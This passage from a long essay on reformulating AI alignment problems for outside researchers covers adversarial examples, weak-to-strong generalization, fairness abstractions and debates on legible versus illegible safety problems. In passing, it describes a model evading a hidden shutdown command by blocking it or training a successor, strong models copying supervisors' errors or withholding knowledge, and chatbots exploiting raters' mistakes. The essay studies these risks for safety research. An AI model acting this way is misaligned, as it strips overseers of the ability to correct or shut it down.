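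The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and the researchers consider it only a small setback for ARC's research overall. But they call devoting about a person-year to the conjecture a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of settling it. Since then, ARC has put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

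## What is lost in translation

The programs that did best in the first prize round of ARC's contest mostly relied on sampling, which ARC's researchers hoped to replace. The score measured accuracy correctly, but accuracy was not all that they wanted. Rewarding the wrong thing is one of four ways in which a problem statement can lose what mattered in its source problem:

- An assumption is false in the real case. The off-switch game, for example, assumes a machine that sincerely tries to do what is best for people.
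- The setting differs from the real one. In several experiments on debate, the judge lacked only a text that the debaters could read, whereas a real supervisor might have all the information and still not understand it.
- The success test rewards something else, as in ARC's contest.
- The solver never learns the purpose, and so can't tell which changes to the problem would make an answer useless.

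Many of these losses can be found before work starts by imagining the problem solved exactly as stated, then listing everything else that would have to be true for anyone to be safer. The list is short for the antibody contest. For anyone to benefit, real antibody genes have to resemble the artificial ones, and a laboratory has to install the program. Alignment problems usually produce a longer list, and each item is either another problem to solve or a claim that somebody has to check.

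### Pictures with tiny changes

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could take a photograph that an image-labelling program labelled correctly, change its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and get a different label. Researchers call an input designed to make a system fail an adversarial example. At first, the result was interesting because the programs evidently didn't recognise objects the way people do, and nobody had security in mind.

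Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy soon turned this observation into a precise problem. It starts with an image x, drawn at random from a test set, and its correct label y. An attacker may add a small change δ to the image, where "small" often means that no pixel changes by more than a limit ε. A common limit is 8/255 of the range from black to white, or about 3%. The classifier f fails on this image if some permitted change makes f(x + δ) different from y. The aim is to build a classifier that fails on as few images as possible.

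Anyone who can train a neural network can start on this without knowing about security, and a computer can do the scoring. The change is too small to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so the original label remains correct and nobody has to look at the altered image.

The problem attracted many researchers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty recent papers on defences that used essentially these rules. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2018) kept a list of all papers on adversarial examples, which had passed 1,000 entries by November 2019. It had reached 13,697 when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A Waseda group has continued the list and added 2,806 papers in the following year. These totals give only a rough idea of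 how many people worked on tiny changes, because they include work on other kinds of attack and the Waseda group uses a program to pick the papers.

### Who would attack this way?

Many of the papers on defences presented their work as a contribution to security. Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, took this claim seriously and looked for real attackers who would have to obey the rules. They sorted attacks by how much freedom the attacker has:

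| What the attacker may do | A realistic example |
|---|---|
| Make an undetectable change to an image that somebody else picked | None that they could find |
| Change an image or video freely, as long as its content survives | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Submit anything that wouldn't make a person suspicious | Wearing a disguise to get past face-recognition cameras while guards look on |
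| Submit anything that carries a particular content | Sending spam or malicious software |
| Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Someone pirating a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer makes an image from scratch instead of altering a random one. In both cases, a defence against tiny changes to an image protects against something the attacker has no reason to do.

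The most common example in the papers was a stop sign, which an attacker alters slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it would be much easier to knock the sign over. This requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and always prevents the car from reading the sign. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers already have to make the car safe when a sign is missing.

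The rules also assume that the attacker alters the image. An attacker could instead submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many of the defences they surveyed made this attack easier, because training a classifier to resist tiny changes also made it worse at labelling ordinary images. If the error rate on ordinary images rose from 5% to 15%, for example, the attacker would need about seven attempts on average instead of twenty.

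The success test was also a poor measure of how visible a change is. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard for a person to see, but for most images it counts as a large change because many pixels take on new values. A classifier can therefore score well and still be easy to fool with changes that people would barely notice. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this with the best defence available for images of handwritten digits, which nobody had managed to break within the rules. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, the classifier failed every time. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts.

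Even within the rules, defences often received scores that were too high. Finding the worst permitted change to an input is computationally intractable in general, so researchers tested each defence with the worst change they could find. A poor search made a defence look stronger than it was, so a classifier could score well by making the search fail. Three follow-up studies showed that 18 published defences in total were weaker than reported.

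### What a solution would leave open

Suppose that somebody built a classifier tomorrow that no change of up to 3% per pixel could fool. At least four other things would have to be true before anyone was safer:

1. Somebody wants to attack the system and can do so only by making tiny changes.
2. The attacker can't choose a different image to start from.
3. The classifier hasn't become much worse at labelling ordinary images.
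4. The classifier's mistakes would have caused harm that the rest of the system couldn't prevent.

The first two are the false assumption and the unrealistic setting. Gilmer and colleagues found no application in which both held.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh ordinary mistakes against mistakes under attack. He thought the number of mistakes mattered less to an attacker than whether they were easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many systems. If so, the right balance depends on how often attackers are present. In one of the paper's comparisons, a particular defended classifier was a better choice than an ordinary one only if attackers using the specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time. This condition is useful because someone running a real system could estimate that frequency, though they would still have to show that their attackers would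 use that method.

The purpose of the research had also become unclear. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended a toy problem that was easy to score and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Instead, the best solutions came from training directly on the score, and they didn't seem to protect against other kinds of change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Goodfellow and several colleagues, lists different reasons for studying defences, including stopping attackers and measuring how far machines are from human ability. A defence that protects nobody can still reveal differences between human and machine vision, but readers need to know which goal the researchers had.

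### The verdict in 2025 and 2026

Seven years after Gilmer's paper, researchers still hadn't solved the toy problem of resisting tiny changes to a model's input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

Some researchers object that work on attacks has moved to language models, where there is no agreed definition of a harmful answer and attackers may write anything they like. They argue that researchers who want to understand adversarial examples should go back to formal, well-defined sub-problems, because only these let people measure progress and build on each other's results. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion, though it accepts that comprehensive tests matter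 too.

They considered resistance to tiny changes necessary but not sufficient for resisting attacks in general. An attacker who may change an image in any way can also change it slightly, so failure on the toy problem is a bad sign for the real one, while success is only a mildly good one. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says that nobody will profit from making a computer mistake a cat for guacamole, but that the mistake shows how easily someone can make these systems fail in settings that matter.

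Gilmer and colleagues would probably accept this about the classifier but not about the system that contains it. A car that slows down at every mapped junction can be safe even if its classifier is easy to fool, so whether the condition is necessary depends on what counts as part of the system. Rando and colleagues are right about a system whose safety depends entirely on a model giving the correct output for every input. A developer who worries about rare harmful behaviour and has no other safeguard is in nearly that situation, so the decade of failure is a reason to add one.

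### A weak model supervises a strong one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) designed a stand-in for scalable oversight with more attention to what it left out. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they asked what happens when people train a system much more capable than they are. They had no such system to experiment on, so they replaced the person with a small language model and the superhuman system with a large one.

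This might fail, because a model that learns from a poor teacher might learn the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped that the large model had already learned most of what it needed from its earlier training on text, so that the labels only had to bring out that knowledge. Similarly, a professional translator could guess what the job was from a beginner's clumsy examples, and then do it better than the beginner.

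For each task, they took three measurements. They trained the small model on correct answers and measured its accuracy. They then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

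Suppose the small model scores 60, the ceiling is 80, and the large model scores 72 after learning from the small one. The large model has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the small model's score and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the large model does no better than the small one, and a PGR of 1 means the small model's mistakes did not lower the large model's score.

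Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had taken about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task:

| Task | PGR after ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of questions about language, ethics and common sense | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
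| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the replies without the ratings |

Encouragingly, the students almost always beat their supervisors. The most effective addition was the confidence method, which rewarded the student for keeping confident answers even when they differed from the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, although it made results slightly worse for smaller students.

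The last task is closest to how developers train chatbots today. They usually train a reward model to predict people's preferences and then use it to train the chatbot. Students did worst on this task, and Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual method will probably work poorly on superhuman systems without improvements. None of the changes they tried worked well on every task.

### The list of disanalogies

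Burns and colleagues described two important ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem.

The first concerns imitation. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, because they learn from text that people wrote. They could easily learn to give a human supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, like the bad reporter in ARC's puzzle about the diamond. The large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models. They did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes, but larger students copied fewer, which might not be true with human supervisors.

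The other difference is what they call pretraining leakage. The large models were trained on text by people who could do the tasks well, including discussions similar to some of the test questions, so the right answers were already familiar. A superhuman system might know things that nobody has written down, and those could be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues tested this on a small scale with an image model that had learned from pictures without labels. After training on labels from AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier, the model was considerably more accurate than AlexNet. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend entirely on leaked answers, though recognising objects in photographs doesn't require superhuman knowledge.

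Some of the methods also depended on answers that a real supervisor wouldn't have. On some tasks the student's accuracy rose and then fell during training, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the chatbot task, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. The team also checked its methods against correct answers repeatedly during development. To reduce the risk of misleading themselves, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later.

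A high PGR can hide the most important errors. If the supervisor scores 90%, the student 98.1% and the ceiling is 99%, the PGR is 0.9. The student still answers 1.9% of the questions wrong, and these could be exactly the ones on which people are easiest to deceive. The PGR would be the same if the mistakes were harmless and spread evenly over all the questions.

Even a method with a PGR of 1 on every task that Burns and colleagues tried would make people safer only if it also worked when the mistakes in the labels were human ones and when the knowledge had never appeared in any text. The reward model would have to remain accurate while a developer trained another system to get high scores from it, a step that the experiment left out. The strong system would have to show what it knows during training instead of holding back. Developers would also need some way to tell, without a ceiling for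 comparison, that the method had worked.

This list is about as long as the one for tiny pixel changes, but Burns and colleagues had written down much of it themselves as further work to do. For example, they proposed having children of eight or nine label data for the strongest current models, to see whether the results are similar when the mistakes come from humans instead of a small model.

### Theorems about weak teachers

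Learning theorists and statisticians could take up the problem quickly because it resembled weak supervision, a long-studied problem in which a model learns from cheap and unreliable labels. Burns and colleagues described their problem as a special case of weak supervision. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) draws on this literature and on 1972 results by Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah, which theorists use to measure how flexible a set of rules is.

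A small example shows how a student can beat a teacher whose answers it copies as closely as it can. Two identical parcels weigh 5 kilograms each. The teacher guesses 4 and 8. The student knows that the parcels are identical, so it has to give the same weight for both, and the weight that fits the teacher's guesses best is 6. Adding up the squared errors gives

- teacher's error: 1² + 3² = 10
- student's error: 1² + 1² = 2
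- disagreement between them: 2² + 2² = 8

The student has improved on the teacher by exactly as much as the two disagree. The student's knowledge ruled out the teacher's answer and forced the student closer to the truth.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) considers models that output probabilities. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model that learns from a weak one outperforms it by at least the amount they disagree. In principle, this would be useful to a developer, who can measure the disagreement without knowing any correct answers.

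But the guaranteed improvement in the parcel example depends on the student knowing that the parcels are identical. Otherwise, it could match the teacher perfectly by answering 4 and 8, and both the disagreement and the improvement would be zero. Similarly, nothing stops a system that can predict its supervisors precisely from reproducing their answers. So although the mathematics is sound, the theorem is least helpful in the situation that worried Burns and colleagues most.

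The same paper gives upper and lower bounds on error rate and calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) for tasks in which the model chooses between categories. The main limits come from the quality of the weak model and from what the training rewards. The paper also recommends not training the strong model for too long, which agrees with what Burns and colleagues saw. For alignment, the first limit is more worrying because people will be the weak model. It suggests that methods for helping people judge better, such as debate, will still be necessary even if strong models can surpass the weak models that supervise them.

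The phrase "weak-to-strong generalization" has spread to work with other aims. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) uses it for methods that train models with less labelled data. It describes how a student can surpass its labels by correcting their errors or by extending what it has learned to cases they don't cover well. It also describes the teacher as the stronger model, the reverse of what Burns and colleagues meant. This doesn't matter if the goal is to use fewer labels. But a reader who met the idea there would have no reason to ask what happens when the teacher can't tell whether the student is right, and a method that relies on a better teacher would be no use for oversight.

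### Fairness as a formula

Researchers who try to make algorithms fair have had similar difficulties. In one well-known case, journalists accused a program that predicts reoffending of being unfair because its error rates differed between groups. The company behind it replied that it was equally accurate for each group. Both had a precise definition, and mathematics alone can't settle which one matters. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe five traps in this kind of work:

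- Framing: the model leaves out part of the system that determines whether the outcome is fair.
- Portability: people reuse a solution in a setting for which nobody designed it.
- Formalism: a formula replaces an idea that people continue to dispute, and that can depend on procedure as well as results.
- Ripple effect: introducing the technology changes how people behave.
- Solutionism: nobody asks whether the best answer involves technology at all.

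The main example is software that advises judges on whom to release before trial. The software may be guaranteed to treat two groups almost equally, but judges don't always follow its advice. Suppose it recommends detaining 30% of each group, and a judge follows those recommendations every time for one group but only half the time for the other, releasing everyone else. The judge then detains 30% of one group and 15% of the other, although the software's recommendations met the guarantee.

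The framing, portability and formalism traps correspond fairly well to a false assumption, a different setting and a misleading success test. A list of assumptions can miss the ripple effect, because the assumptions may be true until people start using the solution. For example, a supervisor who hears that a reward model has a PGR of 1 might stop checking its verdicts.

Selbst and colleagues also borrow the concept of "closure by redefinition of the problem" from the sociology of technology. Researchers can come to treat a problem as solved because they have redefined it as something they can solve. This can happen without dishonesty, for example when everyone in a field uses the same formula and a new researcher takes the formula to be the problem.

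### Stating what a problem leaves out

Every problem statement leaves something out, and Selbst and colleagues don't ask researchers to stop using abstractions. They want them to include at least some of the people and institutions around the software and to be clear about where a guarantee ends. Gilmer and colleagues likewise accept research on tiny changes if its authors can give a specific reason for it, which will probably not be security. For the pixel problem, a statement that followed their advice might read:

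> Build a classifier that gives the right label even if someone changes each pixel by up to 3%. We chose this limit because it lets a computer score solutions, but we know of no attacker who would have to obey it. A solution would help us understand why classifiers fail, but it would not show that a product is secure. Please also report errors on unchanged images and on images with altered backgrounds, which we will test separately.

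A solver could read this in under a minute, and it leaves the mathematical problem unchanged. It might put off some people who want to work on security, but they would have been working on the wrong problem.

A description of how the reformulated problem differs from the original also has to stay with it as it spreads. The inventors of the pixel problem thought of it as a toy problem, but within four years dozens of papers were presenting their solutions to it as contributions to security. Burns and colleagues discussed the disanalogies in their setup at length, but people who borrow only the method's name or read only a ranking of results won't see that discussion.

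Seekers can reduce this risk by making the score reflect some of what the statement leaves out. The organisers of a contest on defending against tiny changes to images could subtract points for extra mistakes on ordinary images, which would have immediately exposed the weakness of many early defences. They could also keep a few unfamiliar kinds of change secret until the end, so nobody could train on them. For weak-to-strong generalisation, a score could separately count errors on questions that people are known to get wrong. Seekers cannot adjust the score for something lost in translation that nobody has noticed, so it is worth asking someone who knows the source problem well to go through the list of what else must be true before the statement goes out.

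## Whether the problems that can be stated clearly are the ones that matter

A problem statement can avoid all four kinds of loss and still lead people to the wrong work if the source problem was a poor choice. Researchers from other fields will mostly work on the problems that someone has managed to state for them. If those tend to be less important than the problems nobody can state, better translation will draw even more effort to the wrong problems.

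### Dai's argument

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, goes further and argues that solving some safety problems can do harm. Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily recognise and understand it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. The argument runs as follows:

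1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or to let others deploy it, while a problem that is legible to them appears unsolved.
2. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Illegible problems don't hold up deployment, so leaders may well deploy while these remain unsolved.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to reduce the risk of human extinction, and may increase it. Dai also argues that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

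Suppose a company's leaders know about one alignment problem, which researchers will solve in 2033, but not about a second, which researchers will solve in 2036. They deploy their system in 2033, and it runs for three years with the second problem unsolved. If outside researchers help solve the first problem by 2030, the leaders deploy then, and the system runs for six years with the second problem unsolved. If someone instead persuades the leaders that the second problem is real, they wait until 2036 to deploy.

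The idea came to Dai after hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had often said that the field needed more philosophers, yet felt bad about the news without knowing why. Dai decided that the field had been missing philosophers who worked on illegible problems. On this view, whether it helps to attract outsiders to alignment depends on which problems they are given.

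In a related argument earlier that year, Nielsen (2025) wrote in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work, though well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He worries mainly about the power superintelligent systems will give people, and a system that obeyed its users perfectly would still give them that power.

### Would leaders wait?

Most objections to Dai's argument concern its first step. One commenter called it the halt assumption and doubted it, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. Others expected competition to push companies to deploy even if somebody showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

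Companies have also kept releasing image classifiers, although adversarial examples remain a well-known and unsolved problem. In *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a company that didn't use a solution it already had. While on leave at OpenAI, before it released ChatGPT, he worked out how to mark a language model's text so that someone with a secret key could recognise it with more than 99.9% confidence. A model normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. His method makes the picks with a secret function whose results look random, so the quality of the text doesn't suffer. OpenAI worried, among other things, that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a competitor, and it never deployed the method.

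Dai replies to such objections by replacing "legible problems" with "problems that are actually likely to hold up deployment". The argument then holds, but for fewer problems. Dai's examples include models that express a wish for human extinction or help people build biological weapons on request. Few of the theorems about shutdown or debate are likely to be conditions for release at any company.

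Another commenter gave the example of a model spec, a document that describes how a company wants its models to behave. Leaders understand what it is for, but the commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because its spec was mediocre. If Carlsmith improved the spec, dangerous systems would arrive just as soon but would behave better.

Leaders may not wait even if a problem is made legible. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano writes that there probably won't be a strong consensus about catastrophic risk before systems already pose it, and that even with a consensus the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way. This prediction equally weakens Dai's case for explaining obscure problems and the case against solving familiar ones.

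Leaders might still wait to release a system they thought could kill millions of people, since most of these examples involve systems that could do only limited damage. Dai's argument could therefore be right about the releases that matter most even if it is wrong about most past ones.

### Does solving a familiar problem leave less time?

Even if leaders do wait, working on a legible problem doesn't always bring deployment forward, because it may show that nobody can solve the problem yet. One commenter suggested that if attacks on AI systems keep beating the defences, the results could support a more cautious policy.

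Wentworth largely agrees with Dai's conclusion but is suspicious of the reasoning, because it argues against doing something good on the grounds that other people will respond badly to it. He thinks the harm is more direct, because people often solve legible problems in ways that make illegible ones worse. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chatbots on people's ratings. This training makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, but the chatbot may also learn to exploit the mistakes that raters don't notice.

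Solving legible problems can also be a step towards solving illegible ones. As Dai describes it, Christiano's argument for this kind of training was that researchers needed to learn how to align current models before they could align much more capable ones. Dai answers that still more obscure problems may be better to work on. But that doesn't show that researchers can skip the earlier steps, and those who do may not get far with the obscure problems.

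The argument also treats legibility as all or nothing, which Dai admits is a simplification. On this assumption, Dai concludes that if working directly on an obscure problem makes it familiar to leaders, the researcher should then move on, because further progress could do harm while other obscure problems remain. A commenter replied that if legibility grows gradually, trying to solve a half-understood problem may be one of the best ways to make it better understood. The experiments by Biyani and colleagues on stop requests, for example, help researchers who want to fix the behaviour and also give leaders a worrying number. There may be no obvious point at which such work starts to do harm.

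How clear a problem seems also depends on the audience. Some readers find it obvious that people could gradually lose their influence as AI systems take over their roles in society, while others think this stops being a problem once the systems are aligned.

One commenter compared Dai's post with a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research. On the commenter's reading, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies aren't working on yet but will care about by the time they deploy systems that transform society. Researchers who think this way agree with Dai about neglected problems but disagree about which ones leaders will come to understand without help. Dai expects many philosophical problems to stay obscure, whereas a researcher who expects the faults of better systems to become obvious can prepare solutions without campaigning for them.

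### Legible to leaders, crisp to solvers

A problem can be easy for leaders to understand and still be impossible for an outside solver to start. A crisp problem has defined terms and an agreed test for solutions, so whether a problem is crisp and whether it is legible are separate questions:

| | Crisp to solvers | Not crisp to solvers |
|---|---|---|
| **Legible to leaders** | Making a model stop when its operator asks, in a fixed set of recorded sessions | Making sure that a chatbot never gives terrorists dangerous help |
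| **Illegible to leaders** | The No-Coincidence Conjecture | How power that people gain through AI might corrupt their values |

Company leaders understand stop requests, and the experiments define success clearly enough for a computer to score most of the results. Leaders also understand why a chatbot shouldn't help terrorists, but researchers have no agreed definition of a harmful answer, since the same chemistry can help a student or a poisoner.

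The No-Coincidence Conjecture, which Christiano proposed and Aaronson describes, concerns a neural network that reads 2n binary digits and outputs n numbers. Suppose the weights are random and each output is negative half of the time, independently of the others. An input then makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so about 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible inputs should do this, or about a million if n is 20. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if no input did. Christiano conjectures that for any network with no such input, there is a short piece of evidence that lets a computer quickly confirm, with about 99% confidence, that the network isn't random.

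An all-negative output stands for a catastrophe, so the conjecture is about whether someone could tell from a network's weights that it will never do something terrible. Aaronson doubts that the conjecture is true, because a network might avoid all-negative outputs for some inscrutable reason, but he likes that it has an answer. Still, it would be hard to persuade a chief executive to delay a product until the conjecture was settled.

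The last example, from Dai's list of neglected problems, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), is that people who gain power over space colonies or vast virtual worlds might come to want terrible things. Many leaders would regard this as science fiction, and researchers have no test for whether somebody has solved it.

Rewriting a problem for another field usually makes it more precise, which helps the people trying to solve it, who need definitions and a test. Dai instead wants people to make problems more legible, so that leaders can see what could go wrong and why it matters to the decision at hand.

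Rewriting a problem can also give leaders a false impression. Suppose someone trains an agent that meets Thornley's three conditions for shutdown, and a board of directors hears that researchers have solved the shutdown problem. A board that had been waiting for a solution would then go ahead, although Thornley's version leaves out most of what Soares and colleagues asked for in 2015. For anyone who writes problem statements, this is probably the most serious form of Dai's worry, because one misunderstood problem is enough to cause it. Dai also suggests telling leaders that there are probably important problems they don't understand, so that they don't base decisions only on the ones they do.

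### Can the field buy talent?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that accomplished outsiders would help much even if they worked on the right subject. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that you can't pay $5 million each to "legible geniuses" from other fields and expect great alignment work. His reasons concern the fields these people come from:

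- In some fields, it quickly becomes clear whether a result is good. People who excel there may do much worse without that feedback.
- They chose a field where others could easily see their talent, even if humanity needed them elsewhere.
- The abilities that alignment needs are rare, so most of them probably lack those abilities.

Newcomers also don't know where the real difficulties are and can't tell good work from bad, and Yudkowsky thinks that funders can't either. He also says that most people already in the field choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that the field has no way of recognising real progress, so a billion dollars of funding would produce mostly noise.

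He isn't against outsiders working on alignment. He concedes that very talented people, especially those in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading, are more likely than a random person to contribute something important. He also imagines that, in a world that survives, half the people who would have gone into string theory work on alignment instead. He would have slightly more hope in promising large rewards for work that turns out to be good, and separately funding people who seem likely to do good work.

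A good problem statement answers part of this objection because it gives outsiders the kind of feedback they are used to. That is how three theorists from outside the original team could find an error in the 2025 debate theorem. But somebody still has to choose the problem, which Yudkowsky would say is the hard part. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* similarly argues that without a mature science of AI, it is prohibitively difficult to build a bureaucracy that reliably tells real solutions from fake ones. Rewarding good work doesn't avoid this difficulty, though results may be easier to judge after several years.

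Aaronson's experience supports both sides. He had spent most of his career on quantum computing, and his best-known contribution to AI safety is the watermark. Some alignment colleagues tell him that they care more about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity than about students who cheat on essays. After several years he still has no systematic answer to what theorists can do, and he asks alignment researchers to send him problems. Yudkowsky would expect this, but it also suggests that theorists are held back partly by a lack of good problem statements. OpenAI's alignment team had hoped that famous theorems about interactive proofs would help with debate, but Aaronson's difficulty was that those theorems need a formal statement to verify. He wonders whether formalising "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" is 90% of the problem.

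### The streetlight

Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) suggests how a field could drift towards the wrong problems even if everyone in it means well. It begins with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth then imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem with the diamond and the cameras. She comes to understand why it is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the people left in the field will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems are valuable.

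Some people turn away from the hard problem sooner. A third newcomer, Carol, briefly wonders how anyone could train a system without trusting the cameras at all. She can't see where to start, so she adds an assumption that makes the problem easier and tells herself that the problem was impossible without one. An outsider who receives Carol's version can't tell that she added the assumption because she was stuck.

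Complexity theorists have had the most success with Bob's subject, debate, so Wentworth would not accept eight years of theorems about it as evidence that the field is making progress. He wants people from other fields, above all physicists. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to begin. He thinks the work takes roughly the skill of a postdoctoral physicist, and that the newcomers should form a community mostly separate from the existing one. He would teach outsiders the original problem, whereas UK AISI reformulates it for them.

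In a later review of the post, one critic wrote that much of what Wentworth describes is sensible prioritisation of problems that people can solve. Suppose one problem matters ten times as much as another, but a researcher has a 1% chance of making progress on it and a 30% chance on the lesser one. Working on the lesser problem then has three times the expected value. Wentworth could accept this arithmetic but reply that the lesser problem is worth nothing, because solving it removes no obstacle to humanity's survival. The disagreement is about whether easier problems have any value, which his story about Alice and Bob doesn't settle. He says himself that the easy things could turn out to be the right ones.

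The critics also disagree about which work researchers choose because it is easy rather than important. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* criticizes Christiano's research at the time as an attempt to solve alignment with over-clever mathematical proofs, when nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, hacks and intuition. Wentworth thinks the easy work is the kind that quickly produces tangible results, so accepting both criticisms would leave little to work on.

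### What clear statements have achieved

In slides for a 2023 talk, *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson advises people to start wherever they can make progress. He thinks a science generally needs either data or a clear mathematical theory, because researchers need an external way to find out when they are wrong. Without one, people working on the most important problem may be unable to tell that they have misunderstood it.

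Precise statements have exposed errors of this kind. When Aaronson and John Dunbar, then an undergraduate, tried to state the No-Coincidence Conjecture for random neural networks, they found that it makes sense only for some of the rules that neurons use to turn a total into an output. With the common rule that replaces negative totals with zero, a deep random network gives nearly the same output for every input, so the two cases usually can't be told apart. Subtracting a suitable constant from each neuron's output fixes this. The conjecture remains open, but researchers now know which version to work on.

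A second example is a secret command that shuts a model down. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues argued that a developer could hide such a command in certain kinds of model so that nobody could find it by studying the weights, if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Other theorists have since found technical problems in the paper. Stating the claim precisely also made it easier to see a larger gap, which is that a command nobody can find may still be easy to remove. A model could surround itself with code that blocks anything resembling a shutdown, or train a successor that lacks the command. Aaronson now asks how to define a command that a model could remove only by giving up abilities it needs.

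Partial results can also add up to something useful. Adam Shimi argues this in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), written for the alignment company Conjecture. He wouldn't bet on any alignment proposal of the time, but he thinks sciences usually advance through ideas that are partly wrong. Copernicus's astronomy at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the older system it replaced. Chemists worked out the formulas of basic molecules by combining several approaches, each of which captured only part of the answer. Shimi's example from alignment is a set of theorems about whether machines with many different goals would seek power. He doubts some of their assumptions, but says the formal version made it easier to see how much depends on the way a system acquires its goals.

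History is less reassuring than these examples suggest, because people remember the crude ideas that worked. One commenter bet that plenty of worthless ideas also looked worthless at first. The commenter added that a scientific idea could succeed by being useful for something, whereas an alignment idea has to help with one particular problem. Another pointed out that some famous problems have no solution, such as finding a general formula for equations of the fifth degree. If alignment has no solution either, that would be valuable to know, and proving it would usually require a precise statement of the problem.

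Yudkowsky thinks that alignment can't follow the usual pattern, in which young optimists fail and become wiser, because the first major failure could kill everyone. This is a strong objection to learning from mistakes with powerful systems, but it matters much less for mistakes in a definition or a proof, which a colleague can find at no risk to anybody. Finding them still takes time, and Shimi himself expected to have only five to 15 years.

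### What would count as evidence

Dai's first step is the easiest to check, because companies' release decisions are often public. A company would provide evidence for Dai's argument if it held back a system because of a problem its leaders understood, then released it soon after solving that problem while less familiar ones remained. Releases with well-known problems unsolved would count against the argument, unless the systems were too weak to worry leaders. Dai's list of problems can also be used to test the argument, but this will take longer. If leaders come to understand most of those problems without anyone campaigning, there will be less reason to put explanation ahead of solutions.

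Theorems that answer insiders' questions would probably not impress Yudkowsky. MIRI's essay sets a harder standard, the ability to notice the fatal difficulties without prompting, so he would presumably be impressed by an outsider who found a serious flaw that insiders had missed. His critics would judge outsiders' results by whether later researchers use them. But researchers can follow fashions, so wide use is weak evidence that a result brings anyone closer to a safe system.

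His claim that the field can't recognise progress is easier to test. Funders could have several experts independently rank the same old proposals, then compare the rankings with what each proposal contributed over the following years. If the experts disagreed and their rankings predicted nothing, he would have a strong case. Agreement alone would prove little, since experts with the same training may share the same mistakes.

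The best evidence on Wentworth's claim is whether researchers eventually drop the assumptions that made a problem easier. ARC started with random networks and says it intends to move on to trained ones. If its methods carry over, and people use them to estimate the risk of rare failures in real systems, the easier problem will have been a useful step. If researchers are still refining methods for random networks in ten years, Wentworth will have been right about that problem, even if the mathematics is excellent.

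## Which alignment problems suit outside solvers

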